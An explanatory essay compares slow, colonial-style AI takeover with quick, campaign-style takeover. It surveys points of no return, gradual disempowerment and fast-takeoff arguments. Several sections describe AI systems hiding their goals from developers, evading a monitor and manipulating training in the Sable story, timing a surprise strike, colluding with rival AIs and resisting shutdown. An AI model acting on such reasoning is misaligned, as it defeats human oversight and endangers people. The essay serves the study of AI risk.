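# Would an AI takeover be slow like colonialism or quick like a military campaign?

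## What a slow or a quick AI takeover would mean

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals people would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future. Researchers who study the risk disagree about how likely a takeover is and how long it would take. Some picture a gradual change over decades, much like European colonialism, while others picture something closer to a military campaign that ends within weeks or months. In a mixed view, AI systems spread through the economy and government for years, then take control quickly.

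Suppose a person living in the Americas in 1492 hears of strangers from across the sea and suspects they will come to conquer. That person would want to know how much time is left. If the conquest takes many decades, the peoples of the Americas can study the invaders, copy their weapons and tactics, and put aside their quarrels to fight together. If it is faster, they won't have time to finish any of this.

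The definition of takeover is broad enough to include a world in which AI systems run companies, police forces and supply chains toward goals that have drifted away from human ones, and people live comfortably but are no longer in control. It does not require robots in the streets, a formal change of government or human extinction. If people trade and compete with very capable AI systems but still get their way on the large questions, that is not a takeover. The definition also excludes a coup by people who use obedient AI as a weapon, however bad it might be.

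### Takeoff and takeover

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, define takeoff as the period between near human-level AI and AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They also give an alternative endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work. They call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

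Definitions of takeoff speed vary. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) defines a "hard" takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and a "soft" one as lasting perhaps many months or years. An eight-month takeoff would be soft by this definition but fast by the earlier one. A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, focuses on an earlier period, from AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact to AI that reaches human level, arguing that the bigger disagreement about speed concerns this period. Two people who both expect a "slow takeoff" may therefore be predicting very different things.

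Takeoff speed measures how quickly AI systems become more intelligent, not how quickly society changes. Sarma wrote his note to make this point, because the phrase "intelligence explosion" leads people to imagine upheaval in the world around them. He also argued that a hard takeoff could disrupt society less than a soft one, since more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. That conclusion holds only if the designers have got the systems' goals right, and in a takeover they have not. His distinction applies even then, because a system could become far more capable in a week while governments and high streets look the same.

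Takeoff and takeover can happen at different speeds. A fast takeoff could lead to a slow takeover if a research system went from human level to far beyond it in three weeks, but only a handful of data centres could run it, it had no robots, and its owners restricted what it could reach. It might then spend fifteen years gathering money, allies and machinery before it made any important decisions. A slow takeoff could lead to a fast takeover if AI improved steadily for fifteen years while regulation kept it out of most of the economy, and then a system with goals its makers never intended suddenly disempowered people by force. People would have watched AI's abilities grow for years but seen almost no loss of control until the last few weeks.

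Takeoff speed still matters to anyone hoping to prevent a takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to give safety researchers a much better idea of the systems they must deal with. They also expect concern to spread through society, so that safety work might get as much support as work on climate change, or more, and perhaps grow to hundreds of times its earlier amount. But these benefits depend on the takeover not coming early in the takeoff.

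### Three dates

To say how long a takeover lasts, one has to choose a beginning and an end, and three dates compete for the part.

- First usable evidence is the date on which people in a position to act could recognise a takeover under way, from signs strong enough to act on.
- The point of no return is the date after which people can no longer realistically change the outcome, even if AI systems do not yet visibly rule.
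- Visible loss of control is the date on which an ordinary observer would agree that AI systems are in charge.

The response window is the time between the first usable evidence of a takeover and the point of no return. It can be short even when the takeover looks slow. Suppose usable evidence appears in year 10, the point of no return passes in year 11, and AI rule becomes obvious to everybody in year 40. People have one year to respond. In a faster hypothetical takeover, evidence appears in year 1, and the point of no return and open AI rule both come in year 4, so people have three years to respond.

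People may also never have a window in which to respond. Charbel-Raphaël (2024), in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, pointed out that people might cross the point of no return without noticing and be quite happy afterwards. Many people who worry about AI place some hope in a warning shot, a limited and visible failure or attack by an AI system that could prompt people to act before a larger one. But if the first convincing evidence comes after the point of no return, it will be too late to respond, even if AI systems don't rule openly until years later.

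### Why the point of no return matters most

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He had career planning in mind, since someone who means to train for years before working on AI risk needs to know how long they have. He thought it was a mistake to plan around the day on which AI systems hold firm political control, order humans about and monopolise violence, because by then it may have been too late for years. He thought the date that matters might come well before anyone deploys a superhuman general AI, and before world output doubles in the space of four years, a common yardstick for AI's economic effect.

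In one of his three examples, developers have built a superhuman AI agent and still keep it confined. Nobody knows how to give such a system acceptable goals, other developers are about to build their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. Those developers will deploy their systems, and nobody can oppose them except with another system that is no safer. People have already lost at that point, although the conquest of the world might take years more.

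In another example, many weak and narrow AI systems, none of them superhuman, are used across the economy and are beginning to drive a slow takeoff. Capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and the systems are so profitable that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise. Powerful factions have used it so much that public debate is too tribal for anyone to get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

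The examples differ greatly in pace and mechanism, and the one about persuasion tools doesn't require any AI system to seek power. In all of them, humans would still hold every office on the decisive day. Kokotajlo quoted Ord on climate change as a comparison. Its effects arrive long after their causes, so a society can pass the point of no return while conditions still look tolerable, and the time to study the problem is while people can still act. Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. He later added that forecasts of AI takeover should count only points of no return that AI itself causes, and not those caused by, say, a nuclear war or a pandemic.

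He has applied the same test to conquest. He counts a conquest as complete once a people has no realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst harm comes a century later. The person in 1492 should therefore worry about the last date on which resistance could have worked.

Two months after the essay, Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* considered how the point of no return could pass while the economy still seemed normal. He argued that an AI system could win without governing anything, as long as it neutralised the people who would stop it, perhaps by supporting officials who already believe that its safeguards work. In one of his scenarios, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, and the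 point of no return soon passes. The economy changes much more slowly, because the system is so expensive and is held back by restrictions and a shortage of computing power, so someone watching growth figures for signs of a takeover would see them too late.

Kokotajlo also offered European colonialism as a precedent for a point of no return that comes before growth speeds up. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on roughly its ancient trend and did not accelerate much until around 1850. He thought the colonial point of no return had passed by 1700. He called the analogy far from perfect and the arguments inconclusive, and accepted that an AI point of no return might instead coincide with faster growth or follow it by years. In a later review of the piece, he still expected the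 point of no return to come first. His scenarios show that this order is possible, but they give much less reason to think it probable, since he built them to illustrate it.

The date of 1700 is also open to dispute, since a point of no return is easier to see in hindsight. In 1800, China and several Indian states were still major powers, and Europeans in much of Africa depended on the goodwill of local rulers. Hardly anyone then expected Europeans to control as much of the world as they did by 1890.

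### Whose point of no return

A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* raised a more basic difficulty. The commenter agreed that one must act before an outcome to prevent it, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world, because it exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. For example, the moment when it becomes impossible to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on the means of stopping it. Suppose a one-kilogram ball falls from rest, and the only way to stop it is a net that breaks if the ball's momentum exceeds X kilogram-metres per second. Gravity adds 9.8 of these units every second, so the point of no return comes X/9.8 seconds into the fall. That is five seconds for a net that holds 49 units, and ten seconds for a net twice as strong.

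The commenter also doubted that people lose influence over something as complex as AI development at an identifiable moment. In the commenter's view, they lost a little when OpenAI launched, and a little in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on giving machines the right goals. The commenter thought a historian could date an AI takeover, but that the point of no return depends on what one assumes people could have done. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a "we" with some influence today, so it comes when most of that remaining influence is gone, regardless of earlier losses.

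The objection does not refute the main argument, but it changes how one should read any proposed date. A forecast that the point of no return will fall in a certain year means little unless the forecaster says who is supposed to act and by what means. The "we" of the 2020 essay is a small community of people working to reduce AI risk. If governments stopped listening to that community, as in the persuasion example, it would have passed its point of no return, but governments would not have passed theirs while they could still cut the electricity to every large data centre.

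The date can also move with preparation. A state that has located the data centres, written the legal orders and rehearsed the shutdown can still act at a stage when an unprepared state cannot. An estimate of the response window based on today's level of preparation may therefore be wrong for people who have had five years to get ready.

Gabriel Alfour distinguishes a hard point of no return, when AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off, from a soft one, when people could turn them off but won't want to. They won't want to because the systems are bound up with the economy, the armed forces, geopolitics or even romantic relationships. He thinks the soft point is quite likely to come first and would be roughly as hard to undo. One reader objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence in a given year doesn't show that such a point has passed. Alfour answered that he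 meant a condition in which AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that hardly any independent will to govern remains. The reader's objection seems right where only opinion has shifted, but it has less force where a shutdown would also stop wages and food deliveries, because then even a determined government would hesitate. The word "realistically" in the definition has to cover both a lack of means and a lack of will.

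### Colonialism and campaigns

In this debate, "colonialism" is shorthand for a slow takeover and "military campaign" for a quick one, but the two overlap. Colonial expansion went on for centuries through trade, settlement, treaties and many military campaigns, some of them very short. Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico, as Kokotajlo notes. But most people in the region did not come under effective Spanish control until much later, so some readers of the history deny that "conquest" is the right word for what Cortés achieved.

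Both sides can have their facts right, because the capital fell quickly and Spanish rule spread slowly. If the test is whether the invaders could still be thrown out, the fall of the capital is the important date, provided that nobody had a realistic chance of expelling the Spaniards after it. A long European presence did not always lead to irreversible rule. The Portuguese held port cities on the coast of East Africa for a long time, but their grip on them remained tenuous.

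An AI takeover might be similarly uneven. AI systems could spread through firms and ministries over thirty years, with several short contests for control of a power grid, an army or a large computing cluster. People might win some of these and recover from losing others. They would lose the chance to respond at the first defeat they could not reverse, which could come in the third year or the twenty-ninth.

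## The case that takeover would be quick

People who expect a quick takeover usually expect it to begin inside an AI company. AI systems learn to do the work of the company's researchers, and the company runs a great many copies of them. The copies build better systems, which in turn do better research, until one system, or a group of copies of it, is far more capable than anyone else. If people would not endorse its goals, it hides this while they could still shut it down. It acts openly only when it is likely to win, and the open phase takes days or weeks.

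The simplest version is called "brain in a box". A single system rapidly becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. The system starts with no army, money or official position, so its success depends almost entirely on how big the jump in ability is and whether anyone notices it.

### From automated research to a sudden jump

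*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimated how quickly AI could improve once AI research was automated. A leading laboratory then had a few hundred researchers and engineers. Aschenbrenner thought automation could give it the equivalent of more than 100,000 times as many, or over 30 million for a laboratory with 300. He estimated that better algorithms were roughly tripling what a given amount of computing power could do each year. Automated researchers might produce a 100,000-fold gain in one year, which would take a decade at the old pace.

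According to Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it, so a company that can train one automated researcher can run vast numbers of copies in parallel. The institute cites an estimate that AI would take less than a year to go from human level at AI research to vastly superhuman.

A huge research staff does not guarantee a jump, however. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines the term as what happens when a machine gets fast, consistent returns on work to improve its own cognitive powers, over an extended period. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes twelve months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + ... months, which never exceeds two years. If each takes one and a half times as long, the fifth alone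 takes about five years. Copying researchers multiplies the effort, but progress could still follow the slower pattern, because good ideas may become harder to find and experiments use computing power that the copies also need.

If the jump happens, the system or its owner may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) argues that this could happen partly because anyone who holds a program can copy it perfectly and run it on all the available hardware, while nobody can copy a brilliant person's brain. Even if several developers built very capable systems at the same time, small differences between them would probably compound, and one system might come to dominate the others.

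### Hide, then strike

The classic account of what such a system would do next is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020) summarises the phases of his takeover scenario. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the system takes over most of the work of improving itself and becomes strongly superintelligent. Then, in the covert preparation phase, it develops a robust plan for its long-term goals and may hide its intentions from its programmers so that they don't shut it down. By the overt implementation phase, it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide. Bostrom thought one could predict the outcome without knowing how the system would achieve it, provided that the system had no intellectual peers and people had not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

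Almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach if an AI system survives, keeps that goal and has more resources. A system whose developers would retrain it if they knew its goal therefore has a reason to hide the goal and behave well while they can still retrain it, even if it isn't hostile or resentful. A system with good goals would also behave well, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what a system would do with more power.

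Once the system acts openly, delay helps its opponents. At the start they may not know which system is attacking, where it runs, or which of their own computers they can trust. They have to agree on the facts, find someone with the authority to act, persuade foreign governments to switch off data centres in their territory, and then carry out the plan. Suppose this takes three weeks. An attack that wrecks communications and command within one week might succeed, but would fail if it were spread over two months. Surprise lets an attacker win with less power than a long war would require, so a strategic agent that has to fight would prefer a short fight.

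Governments may be slow to act even when they are not under attack. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would force people to make decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

The argument for speed covers only the part of a takeover that people can see, and covert preparation could last for years before that. The argument also assumes a fight, and a system that expected people to hand it power willingly would have little reason to start one. But if there is a fight, concealment leaves people less time to respond, because it delays the first usable evidence until the point of no return is close or already past.

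### The Sable scenario

The best-known current statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's companion website, they write that if people rush into building smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process. They add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty.

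Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells the story in the middle of the book, which is about a fictional AI called Sable and is meant as only one example of how things could go. Sable becomes much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, and its developers test this by setting it hard mathematics problems on all the chips they have. They have forbidden it to improve itself, and a smaller AI watches for attempts. During the run, Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't recognise, and while thinking this way it decides to escape. The developers plan to release only a weaker version, but Sable manipulates the training process so that this version inherits its aims.

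Some of the released copies then find each other, steal the model and set up an unmonitored Sable on rented computers. It gathers money and human helpers, sabotages rival AI projects and starts to build automated factories. It doesn't try to kill everyone, because it still needs people to keep the data centres running. It also holds off on becoming fully superintelligent because it can't be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals. It secretly causes a slow pandemic, and people respond by giving it enormous computing power to look for cures and by using AI throughout the economy to replace lost labour. With those resources Sable works out how to make a successor share its goals, becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people.

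The stages of this story take very different amounts of time. The original run lasts 16 hours, the preparation lasts long enough for a disease to mutate repeatedly and for AI to spread through the economy, and the end comes quickly. People see plenty of evidence of a disaster but almost no sign of a takeover, and they blame a virus and give more power to the system that made it.

Astral Codex Ten's reviewer, who takes the danger seriously, objected most to Sable's sudden jump in ability at the start of the story. He called the technique that makes Sable smarter an extra, unjustified assumption, because it replaces a world of many competing AIs that improve over years with one in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a leap is likely, he wrote, this is their main disagreement with everyone else, and they should spend more time defending it. He preferred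 AI 2027, a scenario in which developers have some time to catch a misaligned system. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a note on a video version of the story, adds that Sable has several abilities that the strongest models lacked when the video was made, though models might plausibly gain them within a few years. For example, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words, so its overseers have no written reasoning to inspect.

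Other critics reject more of the case. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the blog of the AI company Mechanize, criticizes the book for offering vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The story shows that the steps can fit together, but it can't show that they are likely, and each added twist is another event that has to turn out in the AI's favor.

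### The coup in Chile

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) uses the coup as a precedent for a sudden loss of control to AI. Allende's coalition had won 44 percent of the vote six months earlier, up from 36 percent in 1970, but he could do little to stop the military from turning on him. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. Chin accepts that humans carried out the whole coup, but thinks a sufficiently autonomous AI could conceivably organise something similar remotely.

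The comparison with the Chilean coup works well for secrecy and speed. It also shows that a government can look strong by an ordinary measure, such as its share of the vote, shortly before it falls. It works much less well for the attacker's starting position. The Chilean plotters already had soldiers, tanks, aircraft and a chain of command, and only had to turn these against the government. An AI system confined to a laboratory would have to acquire all of that first, or find a way to win without it.

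The coup is therefore a better model for an AI that already runs much of a country's armed forces. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, points out that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians even under a direct order, which limits what a commander can do with them in a coup. A commander of fully automated forces would not face that limit. Fisher was worried about human commanders, but the point also applies to an AI that controls the weapons. Before such a quick seizure was possible, though, a country would probably need years to automate its forces to that degree.

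Chile also had a warning shot. In June 1973 a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace and failed, so the government knew that part of the army was willing to rebel, but it lacked the means to act on that knowledge. The coup was also reversible, since Chile later returned to democracy. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, because AI capabilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. The coup is good evidence of how fast one government can fall, but weak evidence of how fast anyone could gain permanent control of the world.

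### One laboratory against the world

A natural objection to a quick takeover is that an actor would need a large share of the world's money, weapons or computing power to defeat everyone else, and no laboratory has that. Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* makes a related argument against Aschenbrenner. Giant computing clusters and robot workforces require changes across the whole world economy, because nobody can make much more of one advanced product without making more of every component. People also have to approve plans and move materials, which they do slowly. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next big collider.

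Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that an AI population could quickly come to rival humanity in numbers and resources, even if each copy was only as capable as a person. He compares it to a huge and rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares's story suggests that people might also do the building for the AI, because they think it is helping them. Some writers also point to the conquistadors, who began with very small forces.

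These replies only partly answer the objection. An attacker can disable a power grid without the industry needed to build one. But an AI that runs on that grid needs it until it has machines that can maintain a replacement, which is why Sable waits. Slow factories would delay the point when an AI could do without people, but wouldn't necessarily lengthen the final conflict.

### Plans that meet reality

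Another objection is that intelligence can't replace experience. Wars and political campaigns are full of surprises, and a plan made entirely inside a computer will probably go wrong at the first step. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the need for data may well slow an AI down, but much less than people assume. They cite Einstein, who worked out relativity from very little data. They also note that where failures are expensive, as with satellites, engineers often choose designs that don't rely heavily on any one theory being right.

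The Einstein example fits physics better than war, because generals and voters change their behavior in response to an opponent and planets don't. One reader of Astral Codex Ten applied this objection to persuasion, arguing that an AI has little training data on large-scale manipulation and can produce more only as fast as it can try to manipulate people. Another reader replied that most people will soon talk to chatbots every day and be used to trusting their advice, which would also give an AI a lot of practice.

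Growiec and Prettner argue that people must get a powerful AI's goals right on the first critical try. An AI planning a takeover has a similar problem, because if its first open attempt fails, people will know what they are facing and may shut down every copy they can find. A careful system would therefore want a wide margin for error and backup plans. This makes it more likely to prepare in secret for a long time rather than attempt a quick takeover as soon as it becomes capable.

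### Rival systems

The blogger xuenay (2016) doubted that spreading powerful AI across several companies and governments would help prevent a takeover, although the systems might keep each other in check or people might play them off against each other. Developers in a race have less time for safety work, and more projects mean more chances for containment to fail. If each project had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its system, ten projects would have a 40 percent chance of at least one failure.

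Yudkowsky also expects rival AIs to make deals. In his ideal deal, as Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes it, the AIs would read each other's code, bargain according to what each could expect to win in a conflict, and adopt one shared set of goals. Bayesian Investor doubts that it would go so smoothly, since an AI's values may not exist as an explicit formula and it might deceive the others about what code it is running. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could instead jointly build a third that both trust. People couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a trick. The AIs could respect each other's property and still take ours, just as a farmer who collects a hen's eggs doesn't get a reputation as a thief. They consider it hard to predict whether one dominant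 AI will emerge, and their case doesn't depend on it.

A takeover by several systems could still be fast. In "flash economy", a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch, several AI systems become superintelligent within months and agree to divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves. In the first year production soars, and many people enjoy free housing and food. By the second year they depend completely on the machine economy, whose facilities are too well defended for anyone to stop it.

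Even copies of a single AI might not cooperate automatically. One Astral Codex Ten reader pointed out that two copies of the chess program Stockfish play to beat each other, and that copies in different places receive different information and have to predict what the others will do. The chess example is limited because each copy's goal is for its own side to win. Copies that all aimed for the same state of the world would have much less reason to conflict, although they would still have to coordinate in secret.

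Separate AIs would find it harder to keep a takeover plan secret than a single AI would. Before they could strike together, they would have to find each other, negotiate and hide their agreement, and any one of them might do better by reporting the others to humans. Rivalry may therefore give people early evidence that they wouldn't have against a single system. That evidence would be useful only if people had reason to believe the informer and could act before the other AIs did.

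## The case that takeover would be slow

AI systems could take over slowly, without any plot, as companies, governments and ordinary people hand them work and decisions because they do the job better or more cheaply. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, and nobody intends the total effect. After enough handovers, people still vote, own shares and give orders, but what happens no longer depends much on what they want. This doesn't require AI to improve suddenly or any single system to be far ahead of the rest.

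### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told an early version of this story in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). He worried more about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure than about a malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly defeats everyone, which he thought was probably not how failure would happen. A campaign can measure whether its messages get Bob to vote for Alice, so it can try many and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less use for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Machine learning can search a huge number of strategies for the ones that score best, so it helps far more with the first task than the second.

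People would try to get around this by giving AI systems proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A police force might tell its systems to reduce complaints and make the public report feeling safer. At first, this would mean better policing. Later, the systems would hide failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens, because that would improve the figures more. Companies that deliver value "as measured by profit" would similarly end up deceiving their customers and capturing their regulators. Shareholders would try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers would only persuade them that they had done so.

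In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people at first notice these problems and choose better proxies. He expected the repairs to become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would hand them to AI as well, with another measurable target. Some states might sharply slow their adoption of AI, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Most people would be getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

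Human institutions already show a mild form of the problem. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that influences officers' pay and promotion. Officers responded by recording less crime than there was. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40 percent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough. Crime still fell a lot, and the misreporting came to light because officers could talk about it. Clarke's other example is the pressure on academics to publish, which distorts research but may still do more good than harm. In Christiano's argument, bad proxies lead to disaster only if they get much worse as AI systems get better at pursuing them, and people lose the ability to correct them.

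### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts by explaining why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But the paper argues that the systems' dependence on human work and cooperation matters more, because it forces them to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

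The economy is the simplest case. About 60 percent of American national income has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the total. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because somebody pays the buyer for useful work. If AI does the work, that money no longer goes to workers, and producers lose their incentive to make what people want. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved to other tasks. They would not have that option if AI could do nearly all mental work.

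Firms would have strong reasons to hand work over to AI even if their managers disliked it. AI systems are easy to copy, so a firm can expand without spending years training human experts. Employers must pay human workers a minimum wage and follow safety rules, but have few such duties towards software. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would leave fewer people able to do the work and make AI more necessary.

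The change could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams produce more, but their work reflects the assistant's values more than the person's, economically important work could drift away from human values while still being credited to people.

Culture depends on people in a different way, because ideas and customs need people to believe them and pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them, which loosely limited how harmful a lasting idea could be. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations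 with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily. A much more dangerous set of ideas could spread this way without many human supporters.

States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out the law. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs loyal people to staff the secret police. If AI systems produce most of the taxable income, watch crowds and operate weapons, a government can ignore its citizens much more easily. Politicians may still pass laws, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

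During a slow takeover, each AI system may do exactly what its user asked. Making individual systems obedient would therefore not be enough to prevent such a takeover, though it would do much to prevent the secret revolt that worries people who expect a quick one.

### How one loss speeds up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the economy, culture and the state can keep each other in check can carry harmful influence just as well. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. AI companies could use their profits to win laws that let them replace more workers, then use the extra profits to win more laws.

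Attempts to fix one system can also increase reliance on another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, those people depend on the state. If it controls what people see to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they believe. If citizens respond by demanding more direct control over the state, whoever can manipulate public opinion has more to gain. These fixes may still be worthwhile, but each relies on some other institution continuing to serve human interests while AI weakens that institution too.

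International competition makes it harder for a country to limit AI, because a country that keeps people in charge of its economy and army may become poorer and weaker than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly temporary unless many countries adopt them together.

### A state that stops depending on wages

Suppose a country has 10 million households and a national income of $1,000 billion a year. Workers receive 60 percent of that income, as in the United States, and the owners of capital receive the rest. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent. Over the next twenty years, AI triples national income but cuts the workers' share to 10 percent. The tax rates stay the same, and the government starts paying every household $30,000 a year.

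| | At the start | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $600 billion | $300 billion |
| Tax from wages | $180 billion | $90 billion |
| Tax from capital | $80 billion | $540 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69 percent | 14 percent |
| Average household's wages and grant, after tax | $42,000 | $51,000 |

By the usual measures, this policy is a success. The average household has 21 percent more to spend, even if it owns no capital. After paying the grants, the government has $330 billion left for everything else, up from $260 billion at the start.

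The balance of power has changed much more than living standards have. At the start, a general strike would have stopped most production and left the government with almost no revenue. After twenty years, the same strike would cost the government $90 billion in wage tax, which is less than a third of what it pays out in grants. The owners of the AI industry can threaten to move data centres abroad, which would deprive the government of most of its other $540 billion in revenue. The average household gets nearly 60 percent of its income from the government, which gives the government leverage over households.

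Now suppose that voters elect a party that promises to reduce the country's reliance on AI. The party finds that few people still have the skills to replace the systems, and that taxes on AI fund the grants its voters live on. Its advisers, mostly AI systems, correctly warn that the plan would bankrupt the state, and the party drops it. The plan might have worked in year 8, when most of the skills and wage taxes remained, but the country has since passed the point of no return, even though its elections are fair and incomes are rising.

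In this example, though, citizens have so far lost power mainly to officials and owners, who are also human. It becomes an AI takeover only if those people lose control as well. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. Owners who let AI run their companies and ministers who follow its advice would keep their titles but lose much of their influence. This step is less certain than the loss of tax revenue, because owners have much more reason than ordinary citizens to insist on control and more money to spend on keeping it.

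The closest real-world comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil instead of from its citizens' work. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and people who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich by world standards. They are better examples of countries where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in how the country is run.

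Norway is a counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and a strong democracy. It had democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that a country can prepare. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, ministries and army, and it still taxes their wages. No oil state has ever done without people entirely, so the comparison can show the direction of the effect but not its size.

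The token-tax proposal shows how hard the problem is to escape. Its supporters want to tax AI use while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens. The money could support people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the state depend more on AI.

### Why people might not turn back

A slow loss of influence would be much less dangerous if people could reverse it once they disliked the results. Clarke looked for reasons why they might fail to reverse it. Individual firms and governments gain in the short term from using AI, even if everyone loses later, and the people who profit lobby against restrictions. The harm may also be hard to see, because official figures on health, income and safety all look good when AI systems are working to improve them. By the time the harm is clear, society may have lost the skills needed to manage without AI. Finally, the systems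 may resist being switched off, since that would lower their scores.

The spread of farming shows how some of these pressures can make a change permanent, even if nobody plans or wants it. Many researchers believe that early farmers had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours, so a group that refused to farm risked destruction. After some generations, farmers could not return to foraging, because it would not have fed them all and they had forgotten much of how to do it.

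Clarke's closest precedent is New Zealand, where Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769 and the British had gained much of the control over the country's future by 1872. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, because tribes with guns devastated those without them. Trade made Māori better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848, the British bought more than 30 percent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once they were well established, they began breaking agreements, confiscating land and waging war.

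New Zealand fits the slow case well for most of that century, but less well at the end, when the British used armies to take what they had not gained through trade. The settlers also had their own aims from the start and the support of a government overseas. The AI systems in Kulveit and colleagues' account don't need such aims, so competition between people would have to cause more of the takeover.

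### How slow is slow?

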